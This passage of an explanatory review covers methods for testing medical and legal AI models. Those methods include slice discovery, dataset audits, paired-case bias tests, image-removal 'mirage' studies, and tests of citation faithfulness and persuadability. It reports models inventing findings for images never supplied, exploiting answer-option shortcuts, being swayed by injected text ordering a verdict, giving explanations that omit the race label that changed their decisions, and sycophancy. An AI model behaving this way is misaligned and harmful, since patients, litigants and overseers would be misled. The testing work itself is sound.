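Domino therefore missed nearly two-thirds of the slices known to exist. If it reports no failing slices in a model, that is weak evidence that there are none, and its developers warn that such tools could give a false sense of security. Every test problem contained a real slice, so the 36% does not measure how often Domino would report a meaningless slice in a model with no real ones. The multiple-comparisons problem makes such false reports a serious possibility.

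Eyuboglu and colleagues found that a much simpler method beat Domino's mixture model at finding shortcuts. On photographs where the correct answer was correlated with an unrelated feature, it worked better to group the cases by label and model output, with all the misses in one group, all the false alarms in another, and so on. This makes sense because a model that relies on a chest drain will mostly miss patients who have none, so the group of misses is already close to the slice being sought. A hospital looking for shortcuts could reasonably start by having a radiologist review the misses.

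Domino needs only the outputs of the model under test, so a hospital can use it on a commercial product. But its clusters and their names come from a different model. If that model places X-rays with and without some feature close together, Domino will have trouble separating them, even if the model under test treats them very differently. Konforti and colleagues' objection to naming slices with a second AI model also applies to Domino.

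Requiring several methods to agree can reduce false alarms. When Cajas and colleagues tested shortcut detectors on artificial data, three of them gave false alarms. These disappeared when the researchers counted a shortcut as present only if at least seven of 12 detectors flagged it. Agreement was harder to interpret on real chest X-rays. In one collection, between six and eight of 13 detectors flagged patients' sex as a shortcut, but this fell to between three and five of ten when the researchers left out the three unreliable detectors.

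### Checking the data before training

The methods so far need a trained model, so they can find problems only after someone has paid to build one. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration that looks for possible shortcuts in the dataset instead. It gives two scores to each recorded attribute of the data, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph.

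*Utility* measures how much an attribute reveals about the correct answer. Call the attribute A and the answer Y. Utility is based on their mutual information,

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. Suppose half of a set of skin photographs show cancer. Without further information, the uncertainty is one bit, the same as for a coin toss. Now suppose that one camera took 80% of the cancer photographs and 20% of the others, and a second camera took the rest. Anyone who knows the camera can guess the diagnosis correctly 80% of the time, and the remaining uncertainty is about 0.72 bits. The mutual information is therefore about 0.28 bits. G-AUDIT adjusts this figure so that attributes with different numbers of categories are comparable.

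*Detectability* measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. G-AUDIT trains a network to predict the attribute, then calculates the mutual information between its predictions and the true values. A network might guess the camera by recognising the cancer, so G-AUDIT trains one network on only the cancer images and another on the rest, so that neither can use the diagnosis to predict the camera.

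An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it scores high on both measures. In the retinal photographs with two different widths, for instance, the width had almost the highest possible utility for identifying diabetic retinopathy, but a network could exploit it only if some trace of the original width remained after resizing.

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, some of them cancerous.

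| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three riskiest attributes describe the photograph rather than the patient, and probably stand in for the camera or clinic. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit, but a network could still largely recover the original height and width. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) explains how attributes of an image can stand in for the clinic, using the example of skin images from two clinics with different cameras. One clinic mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer, and the other was a general practice with far fewer cancers.

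Even a weak link between an attribute and the answer can be enough to matter, such as a utility of 0.05 on a scale where 1 means that the attribute gives away the answer. To see how much harm such a link could do, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images and gave it about the same utility. They trained a network on these images, and its AUC fell by about 0.2 when they tested it on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly visible and the test was designed to mislead the network.

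G-AUDIT can only score attributes that somebody has recorded. It would have detected the chest-drain problem automatically, as Drenkow and colleagues suggest, only if the dataset had recorded which patients had drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had to add that information by hand. An attribute can also score highly for a legitimate reason. Age affects the risk of skin cancer, for example, so a network might be right to take it into account. Someone who knows the field still has to decide which attributes are legitimate.

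### Why a weak slice does not reveal its cause

A model can do badly on a group of cases because its training data contained few of them, because many of their labels were wrong, because the cases are hard, or because they lack a cue that the model relies on. These causes can produce similar gaps in performance. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues showed this with a network that sorted photographs into 20 broad categories and put 90% of the mountain pictures in the right one. This fell to 71% when they removed three-quarters of the mountain pictures from the training data, and to 73% when they kept them all but mislabeled a quarter. A tester could not tell from these two scores alone which network needed more pictures and which needed corrected labels.

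The chest-drain result is ambiguous in the same way. The network may have relied on the drain, but untreated collapsed lungs are also often small, and radiologists commonly miss them. A network that ignored drains might therefore still do worse on patients without one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the gap.

More records can narrow the possibilities. Doctors also use chest drains to remove fluid, so some patients have a drain but no collapsed lung. If the network often reports a collapsed lung in these patients, the difficulty of spotting small collapses can't be the reason for these errors. But the network might be reacting to other abnormalities in their lungs. X-rays of the same patient before and after doctors insert a drain allow a closer comparison, but the treatment also changes the lung.

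## Altering the input to medical models

A tester can isolate the effect of a chest drain on a model's output by erasing the drain from an X-ray and leaving the lung unchanged. The tester decides beforehand whether the alteration should change the output, then runs the model on both versions. A drain shows how doctors have treated the patient but not whether the lung is still collapsed, so the model fails if erasing the drain changes its output.

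The tester has to decide before testing how the model should respond to a change, because people can explain almost any result afterwards. Suppose a model rates a skin lesion as more dangerous when the tester changes the patient's age from 30 to 70. One person may call this bias and another good medicine. In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues recommend writing a specification before testing that lists the changes a model for a particular task must withstand.

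### Three types of test

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted this idea from software engineering to programs that process language. Its method, CheckList, has three types of test. A *minimum functionality test* uses simple cases with known answers. An *invariance test* makes a change that should not affect the output. A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

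CheckList was tried on commercial programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative. The table gives results for Google's program in late 2019, with invented medical equivalents.

| Test type | Test | Failures | Medical equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Judge sentences like "I didn't love the food" | 76.4% | Show a large, obvious collapsed lung |
| Invariance | Change a place name in a tweet to an airline | 20.8% | Change the hospital's tag on an X-ray |
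| Directional expectation | Add "You are lame" to a tweet, which should not make it more positive | 34.6% | Edit a fracture into a normal X-ray |

Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs with each other, so they don't need correct labels. A hospital can run them on images nobody has diagnosed, and doctors' past mistakes won't distort the result. But the tests miss any error that affects both outputs equally, so a model that calls every X-ray normal passes every invariance test.

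Testers therefore still need cases with known answers. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* evaluates ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each in 16 versions, which gave 960 responses. The tool rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. Because each case appears 16 times, the evidence is closer to that from 60 patients than from 960, and only some of the 60 cases were emergencies.

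### Removing or replacing the image

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. Developers compare them on *benchmarks*, which are fixed, shared sets of questions. A question in a medical benchmark might show a skin rash, briefly describe the patient and offer five possible diagnoses. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) altered such questions to find out how six models were getting their high scores.

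Their simplest alteration was to delete the image. They picked 175 questions from a benchmark named after the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), choosing only questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 66.3% correctly with the image and 37.7% without. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.4% and 37.1%. Random guessing would give 20%.

Without images, GPT-5 got 66 answers right. Guessing would average 35, with a standard deviation of about 5. Luck can't explain a gap that large, so something in the text must have helped.

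To find out how GPT-5 was answering without the image, the researchers kept the correct answer and replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. When they replaced all four, its score without the image fell to 20%. GPT-5 had therefore been using clues in the original set of options. People who write exams choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, which can reveal the right one. GPT-5 may also have seen some of these questions during training, since many are online, and recognised them by their options. With the image present, the same replacement raised its score to 90.9%, because irrelevant options are easy to rule out.

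The evidence from shuffling the options is weaker. Without images, GPT-5 got ten fewer questions right after the shuffle, o3 (also from OpenAI) 11 fewer and Gemini 2.5 Pro seven fewer. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models relied on the position of the answers. But with images, GPT-5 got eight more right after the shuffle, which they say may be chance. Chance could probably also explain its drop of ten without images.

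Unlike the other models, OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without images, because it often refused to answer. A doctor would want a model to refuse if it hasn't received the X-ray, but a benchmark counts a refusal as a wrong answer.

Deleting an image creates a question with no proper answer. In another experiment, the researchers kept the text but swapped the image for one that made a different option correct. This is a directional test, because the model should switch to the new answer. On 40 such questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%.

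Gu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on brittle associations between images and answers, but acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. The size of the fall doesn't distinguish between these explanations, since a model could fail by sticking to the old answer or by misreading the new image.

The two scores do show that GPT-5 used the images, because they add up to 135%. A model that ignored the images would give the same answers to both versions, and each answer could be right for only one version, so its scores could add up to at most 100%.

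### Describing images that are not there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) studied what models write when the image is missing. They define the *mirage effect* as describing an image that nobody supplied, without expressing uncertainty or presenting the description as hypothetical. They wrote 200 questions about images, such as which type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray, and sent them to models as text with no images attached. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, showed the effect more than 60% of the time on average.

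Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked to check a retinal photograph for diabetic eye disease but was given no photograph. It reported small haemorrhages and yellowish deposits and gave their locations. When asked what tissue a slide showed, also with no image, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. A model that does this may return a diagnosis instead of an error message if a patient's photograph fails to upload.

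The diagnoses also lean towards disease. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of image, each time saying that an image was attached when none was. More responses named a disease than reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, and the diseases included heart attacks and melanoma.

The 60% figure may include replies that were merely vague, because GPT-5 classified the responses and counted each one as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The rate also depends on the setting. Models detected the missing image more often in the companies' ordinary chat apps than when the researchers connected to the models directly, but adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of that advantage.

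Asadi and colleagues then measured how much benchmark accuracy survives without images:

mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%.

They tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy.

The mirage score overstates the problem because it counts lucky guesses. Suppose a model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly with images and guesses at random without them. Its mirage score is 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5%, even though it does no better than chance without the images. One of the three medical benchmarks consists entirely of yes-or-no questions. On the 175 questions that need an image, GPT-5's mirage score is 57%. Subtracting the 20% expected from guessing from its accuracy both with and without images lowers the score to 38%.

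The researchers also trained a small language model that cannot process images, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights. They used 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of chest X-ray questions, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, the model beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average.

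The small model had studied 100,000 questions written in the same way as the test, so it could learn, for example, which kinds of answer tend to be correct. The radiologists had no such preparation. The result therefore does not mean that a program can diagnose patients without seeing their X-rays. Like the image widths that revealed diabetic retinopathy, it shows that a shortcut is available, but not that GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Pro used it.

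Another comparison suggests that models behave differently when they are told the image is missing. In the ordinary mirage condition, GPT-5.1 received the question as if an image were attached. In the guessing condition, it was also told that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess. Its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks in the guessing condition.

Asadi and colleagues infer that GPT-5.1 operates in two ways and picks up hidden patterns in the questions only when it behaves as if an image were there. If so, developers who screen their benchmarks by asking a model to guess will miss many questions that can be answered without an image. But the note also told GPT-5.1 to write down its reasons, so the two conditions differed in more than one way. The researchers say their explanation needs further experiments.

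### The benchmark or the model?

A high score without images is mainly evidence about the benchmark. If a model can answer a question from the text alone, a correct answer doesn't show that the model can read X-rays, or that it ignores the X-ray when it has one. A radiologist could beat chance from a patient's age and symptoms alone, but would still look at the image.

Testing several models on several benchmarks helps to separate the effect of the model from that of the questions. Without images, GPT-5 lost 13 percentage points on the full NEJM benchmark but only 4 on a similar one named after the journal *JAMA*. Since the model was the same, the difference comes from the questions. GPT-4o lost 30 points on the same NEJM questions, and the gap between it and GPT-5 comes from the models, probably in part from GPT-4o's refusals.

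A prompt can test whether a model will report a missing image only if it allows that response. The benchmark prompts in both studies required an answer, so a model that guessed was following instructions. The 200 questions sent as plain text had no such requirement, so they are better evidence that the models themselves have a fault.

This distinction also affects how quickly the results go out of date. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro already had successors when Gu and colleagues' study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, so critics can fairly object that it tested models people were leaving behind. Asadi and colleagues' results partly answer this objection, since some newer versions produced mirages more often than older ones. But the models they tested also predate mid-2026, and the percentages are a poor guide to anything released since. The faults in the benchmarks, however, will last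 as long as developers keep using the same questions.

One possible repair is to remove the questions that models answer correctly without the images. Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro without images and deleted every question that at least one of them got right. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, this left 240 of 1,042 questions. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images dropped from 61.5% on the full benchmark to 15.4% on the remaining questions.

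That drop exaggerates the problem. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. Cleaning would therefore delete about half of even a perfect benchmark. It also leaves the questions on which each model's guess from the text is wrong, which may be why GPT-5.1 did worse than the 20% expected from random guessing. The researchers recommend using the cleaned benchmark only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

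Another approach, called dynamic red-teaming, is to keep changing the questions so that models can't have seen them. MCML (2026), a machine-learning centre in Munich, describes a study of this approach, which can reveal weaknesses in medical AI that fixed benchmarks may miss.

### Making the image worse step by step

Real images are more often poor in quality than missing. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) took images that a model had interpreted correctly and confidently, and degraded them in steps with noise or blur, ending with a completely black image. At each step the model could choose "I don't know". A good model should start choosing it as the evidence disappears.

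The study began with three models, but only MedGemma, an open medical model from Google, gave enough confident, correct answers under these conditions to analyze. LLaVA-Med gave nearly the same answer to everything, and Ovis mostly declined to answer or chose the first option.

For each set of images, the researchers looked for a breaking point, the first step at which MedGemma's share of confident, correct answers was no higher than it could have achieved by always giving the same answer. The table shows what MedGemma did at that step.

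| Images | Still answered (noise) | Answered wrongly (noise) | Still answered (blur) | Answered wrongly (blur) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 retinal photographs | 64.8% | 37.9% | 16.0% | 8.6% |
| 346 skin lesions | 100% | 63.6% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 128 radiology images | 84.4% | 17.2% | 86.7% | 19.5% |

Hao and Floresca also use the word "mirage" for continuing to answer at this point, but they use it more loosely than Asadi and colleagues do. Most of the answers about radiology images were still correct, and a blurred image may contain enough evidence for a sound answer. The answers about skin lesions are more worrying, because MedGemma got most of them wrong and never chose "I don't know" at the breaking point.

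The black images show why a correct answer can be misleading. MedGemma answered 37 of the 128 radiology questions correctly at every noise level and with a black image. The right answer to 34 of these was "No", which was also the model's most common answer when shown a black image. When black images replaced the images of skin lesions, it diagnosed actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch of skin, all 346 times, which was correct for the 64 patients who had it.

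MedGemma's answers depended on the order of the options. On black retinal images, where it seemed to behave best, it chose "I don't know" every time with the options in their original order, but never when the researchers reversed them. On 120 radiology questions with clear images, it answered "No" 66% of the time in the original order and "Yes" 78% of the time in the reversed order. A hospital that tested only the original order could have wrongly concluded that MedGemma reliably recognises an unreadable retinal photograph. Altering the input reveals this sensitivity to order, but finding its cause requires looking inside the model.

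Noise and blur affect the whole image, but a tester can also mask only the region that shows the disease. If the output is still "collapsed lung" after the tester covers the collapsed part, the model must be using something elsewhere in the image. That might be a drain or a legitimate sign, such as a heart pushed to one side. A changed output is harder to interpret, because a black rectangle is unlike anything in the training data and could disturb the model by itself. For comparison, the tester can cover an equally large patch of healthy tissue. Erasing a drain from the image creates the same difficulty if the editing leaves traces.

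### Changing one word about the patient

Text is easier to alter cleanly than an image. A *paired-case test* compares a model's outputs on two versions of a case that differ in one chosen respect. Economists have long tested employers this way with matched job applications.

In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) took 120 real emergency-department cases and made copies of each that differed only in the word giving the patient's race. Five families of open language models then assigned each copy a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, producing 1,440 pairs of answers per family.

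| Model | Pairs with different triage levels | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 |
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 |

The second column alone proves little, because the models' answers included some randomness and could differ between two runs on exactly the same text. But random differences would go in each direction equally often, and most of these went in the same direction. Llama's answer was more urgent for the Black version nine times as often as it was for the White version.

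Some hospitals may use teams of models, in the hope that discussion will correct individual mistakes. The researchers built teams of five copies of the same model. The copies answered separately, then read some of each other's answers over two rounds, and a final step used their answers to make the decision. The researchers tested five models in four arrangements of who could read whose answers, with three runs of each, for a total of 60 runs. The average decision was more urgent for the Black versions in 57 runs, and there was no gap in the other three.

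Averaged over three runs, the gap was only 0.019 to 0.069 of a triage level across the 20 combinations of model and arrangement. Each model's largest gap was between 0.042 (Phi-4) and 0.069 (Mistral). If every changed decision moves a patient by one level, a gap of 0.05 means a net five out of 100 patients get a more urgent level when the record describes them as Black. By comparison, when the models worked alone, their triage levels differed from the hospital's by 0.7 to 1.0 of a level on average.

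The consistency of 57 out of 60 is also less impressive than it looks, because all the runs used the same 120 cases. A gap of 0.05 over 120 cases is a net change of six, so the same few patients may repeatedly account for much of the result. The agreement between five families of models is stronger evidence than the repeated runs, although these models may have learned from similar text. The experiment provides good evidence that the race label affected these models' triage, but much weaker evidence about how large the effect would be at another hospital or in models released since.

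A small average error can still matter if it follows race, because it doesn't cancel out across patients as errors that scatter in both directions partly do. Wang and colleagues argue that such an error is harmful whichever group gets the more urgent level, since seeing one patient sooner in an emergency department makes another wait.

Other checks would probably have missed the effect. Measured against the hospital's own triage levels, the models were about equally accurate for the Black and White versions, so an audit of accuracy by group would have found almost nothing. Reading the models' explanations would not have helped either. In an extra experiment with Qwen3 and Mistral, the model team's decision differed between the two versions in 62 of 720 pairs. None of the 1,983 explanations the models wrote in those cases mentioned race.

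The obvious remedies also failed. At the final step, neither instructing the model to be fair nor removing every mention of race from its input changed the gap much. By then, the triage levels in the earlier answers already reflected the gap. Asking each model to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

Removing the race label before the case reaches any model closes the gap, but only because the two versions are then identical. Real medical notes may contain other clues to a patient's race, and a test that changes one word cannot measure their effect.

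## Paired-case tests of legal and public-service decisions

Court decisions often can't be checked the way a medical diagnosis can. A doctor who suspects a collapsed lung can order another scan, and what later happens to the patient is further evidence of whether the diagnosis was right. If a judge rules that a contract clause is unfair, no later event will prove the judge wrong. A higher court may overturn the ruling, but that is another opinion, and the judges on that court may disagree with one another.

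Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, identify hard cases by picking appeals in which at least one judge dissented. Competent experts reached opposite answers in these cases, so a model's accuracy on them has no clear meaning because there are no agreed right answers.

Testers could grade the reasoning instead, but graders disagree too. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which of two arguments was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, when about 90 agreements would be expected by chance. Models may not be reliable graders either. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for the Polish body that hears appeals about public contracts. All three did reasonably well on the multiple-choice questions but failed the written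 judgment. The marks that models gave often differed from the official examiners' marks.

A paired-case test avoids part of this problem. Even without knowing whether a defendant is guilty, a tester knows that the verdict should not depend on his surname and that it may depend on whether he acted in self-defence.

### Facts that should and should not change the decision

*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a test suite built on this principle for Chinese criminal law. A model reads the facts of a case and lists the articles of the criminal code that apply. The suite then alters the case in one of four ways.

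| Family | Example of a change | Should the list of articles change? |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | The defendant's gender or wealth | No, unless the law makes the detail relevant |
| Robustness | Rewording the facts, or editing one of them | Only if the legal meaning changes |
| Adversarial framing | An added instruction to convict | No |
| Statute confusion | Facts near the border between theft and fraud | Yes, if they cross the border |

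One record in the suite is about bribery, and its edits include the suspect's surrender to the police. Here is an invented pair of the same kind:

- **Original:** Zhao, a city planning official, takes 200,000 yuan from a builder and approves his permit. Police arrest Zhao at work.
- **Altered:** Zhao, a city planning official, takes 200,000 yuan from a builder and approves his permit. Before anyone suspects him, Zhao goes to the police and confesses.

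Articles 385 and 386, on officials who take bribes, apply to both versions. Article 67, under which a suspect who surrenders may get a lighter punishment, also applies to the altered version. A model that gives the same list of articles for both has missed a legally relevant fact. If the edit had given Zhao a university degree instead, the list should have stayed the same.

When a case is altered in an irrelevant way, the model passes if it lists the same articles as it did for the original. When the change is relevant, a different list is not enough, because the model might drop the bribery articles when it should have added Article 67. Chen and colleagues therefore also check whether the model's list for the altered case exactly matches the correct list for that case.

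OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave exactly the right list after 69% of the changes that should have mattered. In a separate test on groups of similar statutes, it picked exactly the right ones in 59% of the cases where at least one applied. In 39% of these cases it left out an article that applied, and in only 6% it chose a similar but wrong one.

The results for irrelevant changes look much worse. When the researchers added misleading text to real cases, such as an invented authority or an order to reach a certain verdict, GPT-5.2 gave the same list of articles only 6% of the time. But real cases in the two collections involve four or five articles on average, and a single added or missing article counts as a change. A model's list may also vary between two runs on identical text, so the 6% would be easier to interpret alongside a rerun of the unaltered cases.

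Chen and colleagues also report that the misleading text turned 56% of GPT-5.2's correct answers into wrong ones, but this percentage is based on very few correct answers. GPT-5.2 was exactly right both before and after the change in only 0.8% of pairs. If these were the 44% of correct answers that stayed correct, it was right on about 0.8 ÷ 0.44, or 2%, of the cases before the change.

The researchers built a system, LexGuard, to reduce these errors. One copy of GPT-5.2 extracts the facts that favour the prosecution, and another extracts those that favour the defence. A logic program then checks whether the facts meet each article's conditions, which the researchers translated into formulas. LexGuard was exactly right after 77% of the relevant changes and on 89% of the cases with similar statutes. Its list stayed the same after misleading text in only 26% of cases. It works only for rules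 that can be written as exact conditions, and many laws rely on words like "reasonable".

### Does the verdict depend on the stated reason?

Courts give reasons so that the losing side can challenge them. This works only if the reasons are *faithful*, meaning that they describe what the decision depended on. In the triage experiment by Wang and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned race, even when changing the race label had changed the decision. A tester can also check whether a reason the model does give had any effect on the decision.

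Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested seven open-weight models with 8 billion to 70 billion weights. They kept the facts of a case the same and changed the legal authority that the model was asked to apply. In their illustration, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without his consent. A model should probably find a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, but not of Article 3, which bans torture and inhuman treatment. If it finds a violation of both and cites the relevant article each time, the citation may have had little to do with the verdict.

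The researchers ran similar swaps on three other collections. For US Supreme Court opinions, the model had to say whether a case belonged to a given area of law, and the researchers changed that area. For confidentiality agreements, they changed the obligation the model had to look for. The third collection, CaseHOLD, is a set of multiple-choice questions in which a model reads an excerpt from a US court decision and picks the legal rule that belongs in it. The researchers replaced the name of the case cited in the excerpt with "Doe v. Roe".

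When prompted to cite the authority they relied on, the models cited the correct one in 66.7% to 100% of answers. Changing the authority changed the verdict in 30% to 76.7% of the human rights and Supreme Court cases, 43.3% to 50% of the contract cases and 0% to 21.7% of the CaseHOLD questions.

Some of these verdicts stayed the same for legitimate reasons. If the facts show no violation of either article, "no violation" is the right answer both times. In CaseHOLD, the rest of the excerpt may be enough to identify the rule, and a lawyer could often do so with the case name removed. The low CaseHOLD figures are therefore weak evidence that the models' reasons were unfaithful.

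To rule out the first explanation, the researchers repeated the human rights test on cases where the correct answer differed between the two articles. In separate tests, they only reworded the question or replaced the second article with a made-up authority. The table shows how often each change altered the verdict.

| Model | Article swapped | Article swapped, correct answers differ | Question reworded | Made-up authority |
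|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% | 48.1% | 13.8% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.0% | 51.9% | 13.8% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6% | 53.3% | 23.3% | 46.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.7% | 21.4% | 14.8% | 17.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36.7% | 43.3% | 16.7% | 10.0% |

When the correct answers to a pair of cases differ, a model that applied the law perfectly would always change its verdict, and one that guessed at random would change it half the time. None of the five models changed its verdict much more than half the time. An unchanged verdict in these cases is always a mistake, but it does not prove that the model ignored the article, because it may have considered the article but misunderstood it.

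A changed verdict is also imperfect evidence that the model used the article. Rewording the question while keeping the law and the facts the same changed up to 23% of verdicts. For both Qwen models, the made-up authority changed the verdict more often than the real one. Each percentage comes from about 30 cases, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. The 95% interval for Qwen3-14B's 31% runs from 14% to 48%. The gap between citing an authority and depending on it is more certain, because it appeared in every model.

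Sadhu and colleagues also added a fake note to the facts, telling the model to find a violation. Five models found one in 73.3% to 96.4% of cases, but many of these cases involved real violations, so the models would often have given that verdict anyway. The note changed the verdict in 18.5% to 41.4% of cases, which is a better measure of the harm it could do.

A lawyer who checks that a cited article exists and is relevant would catch invented citations like those that have reached courts, but would miss a verdict that the model would have reached whatever article it was asked to apply.

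### Changing the advocate

A good legal argument may properly change a judge's mind, but the result should not depend too much on which side has the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis measured how much it did when models acted as judges.

The researchers used 15 split appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models, acting as advocates, wrote arguments for both sides of every case. The judges were 20 model set-ups, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning. In each trial, a judge read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and named the winner. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each advocate would win about half the time if the judge ignored the arguments.

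If two advocates meet n times and win m₁ and m₂ of the trials, the judge's persuadability for that pair is

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

The measure is 0 if the advocates win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins. If one wins 75 of 100 trials, it is (75 − 25)/200 = 0.25. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that tossed a coin would average about 0.04, because 100 tosses rarely split exactly evenly.

Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges scored between 0.08 and 0.20, so the advocate a judge favoured typically won 58% to 70% of the time. For the most uneven pair, the favoured advocate won 63% to 91% of the time, depending on the judge.

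A low score can mean that a judge reaches its own decision on the case and keeps it, or that it cannot distinguish strong arguments from weak ones. To separate these possibilities, the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In another experiment, they had each judge decide without arguments, then showed it the case again with an argument only for the losing side. The table shows four of the 20 judges.

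| Judge | Average win rate of favoured advocate | Winner changed when order reversed | Winner changed after one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69% | 16% | 76% |
| Magistral Small | 61% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5.1 and the much smaller GPT-5-nano have similar win rates in the first column. But in the other two experiments, GPT-5.1 mostly kept its decision, as a judge with its own view would. When the order changed, GPT-5-nano picked a different winner in 58% of trials, which is close to chance, and one-sided arguments usually changed its decision. It seemed hard to persuade in the main experiment because opposing arguments swayed it about equally. GPT-5-nano had the lowest persuadability score, so a court choosing a model by that score would have chosen it.

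These experiments cannot show whether GPT-5.1's decisions were sound, since a stable view may still be a bad one. They do show a fault that can be detected without knowing the right decision, because the order of the arguments should not decide a case. Even the most stable judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, picked a different winner in 11% of trials when the order was reversed, though some of that may be ordinary variation between runs.

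Small differences in procedure also affected the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of cases when the prompt contained a one-sided argument, and in 55% when it also contained the model's earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user.

The study provides some evidence that legal content contributed to persuasion. The researchers had two copies of an advocate model argue against each other and gave one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight comparisons, although only one difference was statistically significant on its own.

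### Summaries of care records

In public services, a model may influence a decision without making it. Some social workers in Britain and the United States now use language models to summarise long case notes, and a summary that understates someone's needs could lead to them getting less care.

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), a London School of Economics study, used the records of 617 older people in London. Rickman used Meta's Llama 3 to copy each record with only the person's gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Four models then summarised both versions, including two that were recent at the time, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma.

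Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences by gender, but Gemma's did. Gemma's summaries used about 5% more words on physical health for men than for women (15,065 versus 14,391) and about 8% more on mental health. The word "complex", often in the phrase "complex medical history", appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair, the man's summary listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's referred to "subsequent health complications".

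Rickman searched the summaries for diagnoses that were not in the records, to check whether Gemma had added illnesses to the men's summaries. He found only 18 across all four models, which suggests that Gemma was mostly leaving out details about the women.

He also checked his measuring tools and dropped a program that scored how positive a text was. It gave different scores to original records that differed only in gender, so it would have indicated bias in the summaries even if there was none.

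Rickman measured the wording of summaries, not the care that people received. A social worker who meets Mrs Smith may notice what the summary left out. The models date from 2024 and are small by today's standards, so the results are weak evidence about current products. But two models released in the same year can differ a great deal on this test, so a council would need to test the one it plans to use.

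### Dialect, names and police calls

A model may infer someone's race without being told. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) studied this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* by adapting a linguistics experiment in which people judge a speaker from a recording. They gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the same sentence with "I am", and asked the models to judge the writer of each text.

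In one hypothetical trial, the models sentenced a murderer after reading a statement by the defendant. They chose the death penalty significantly more often when the statement was in African American English. They were also more likely to convict speakers of the dialect.

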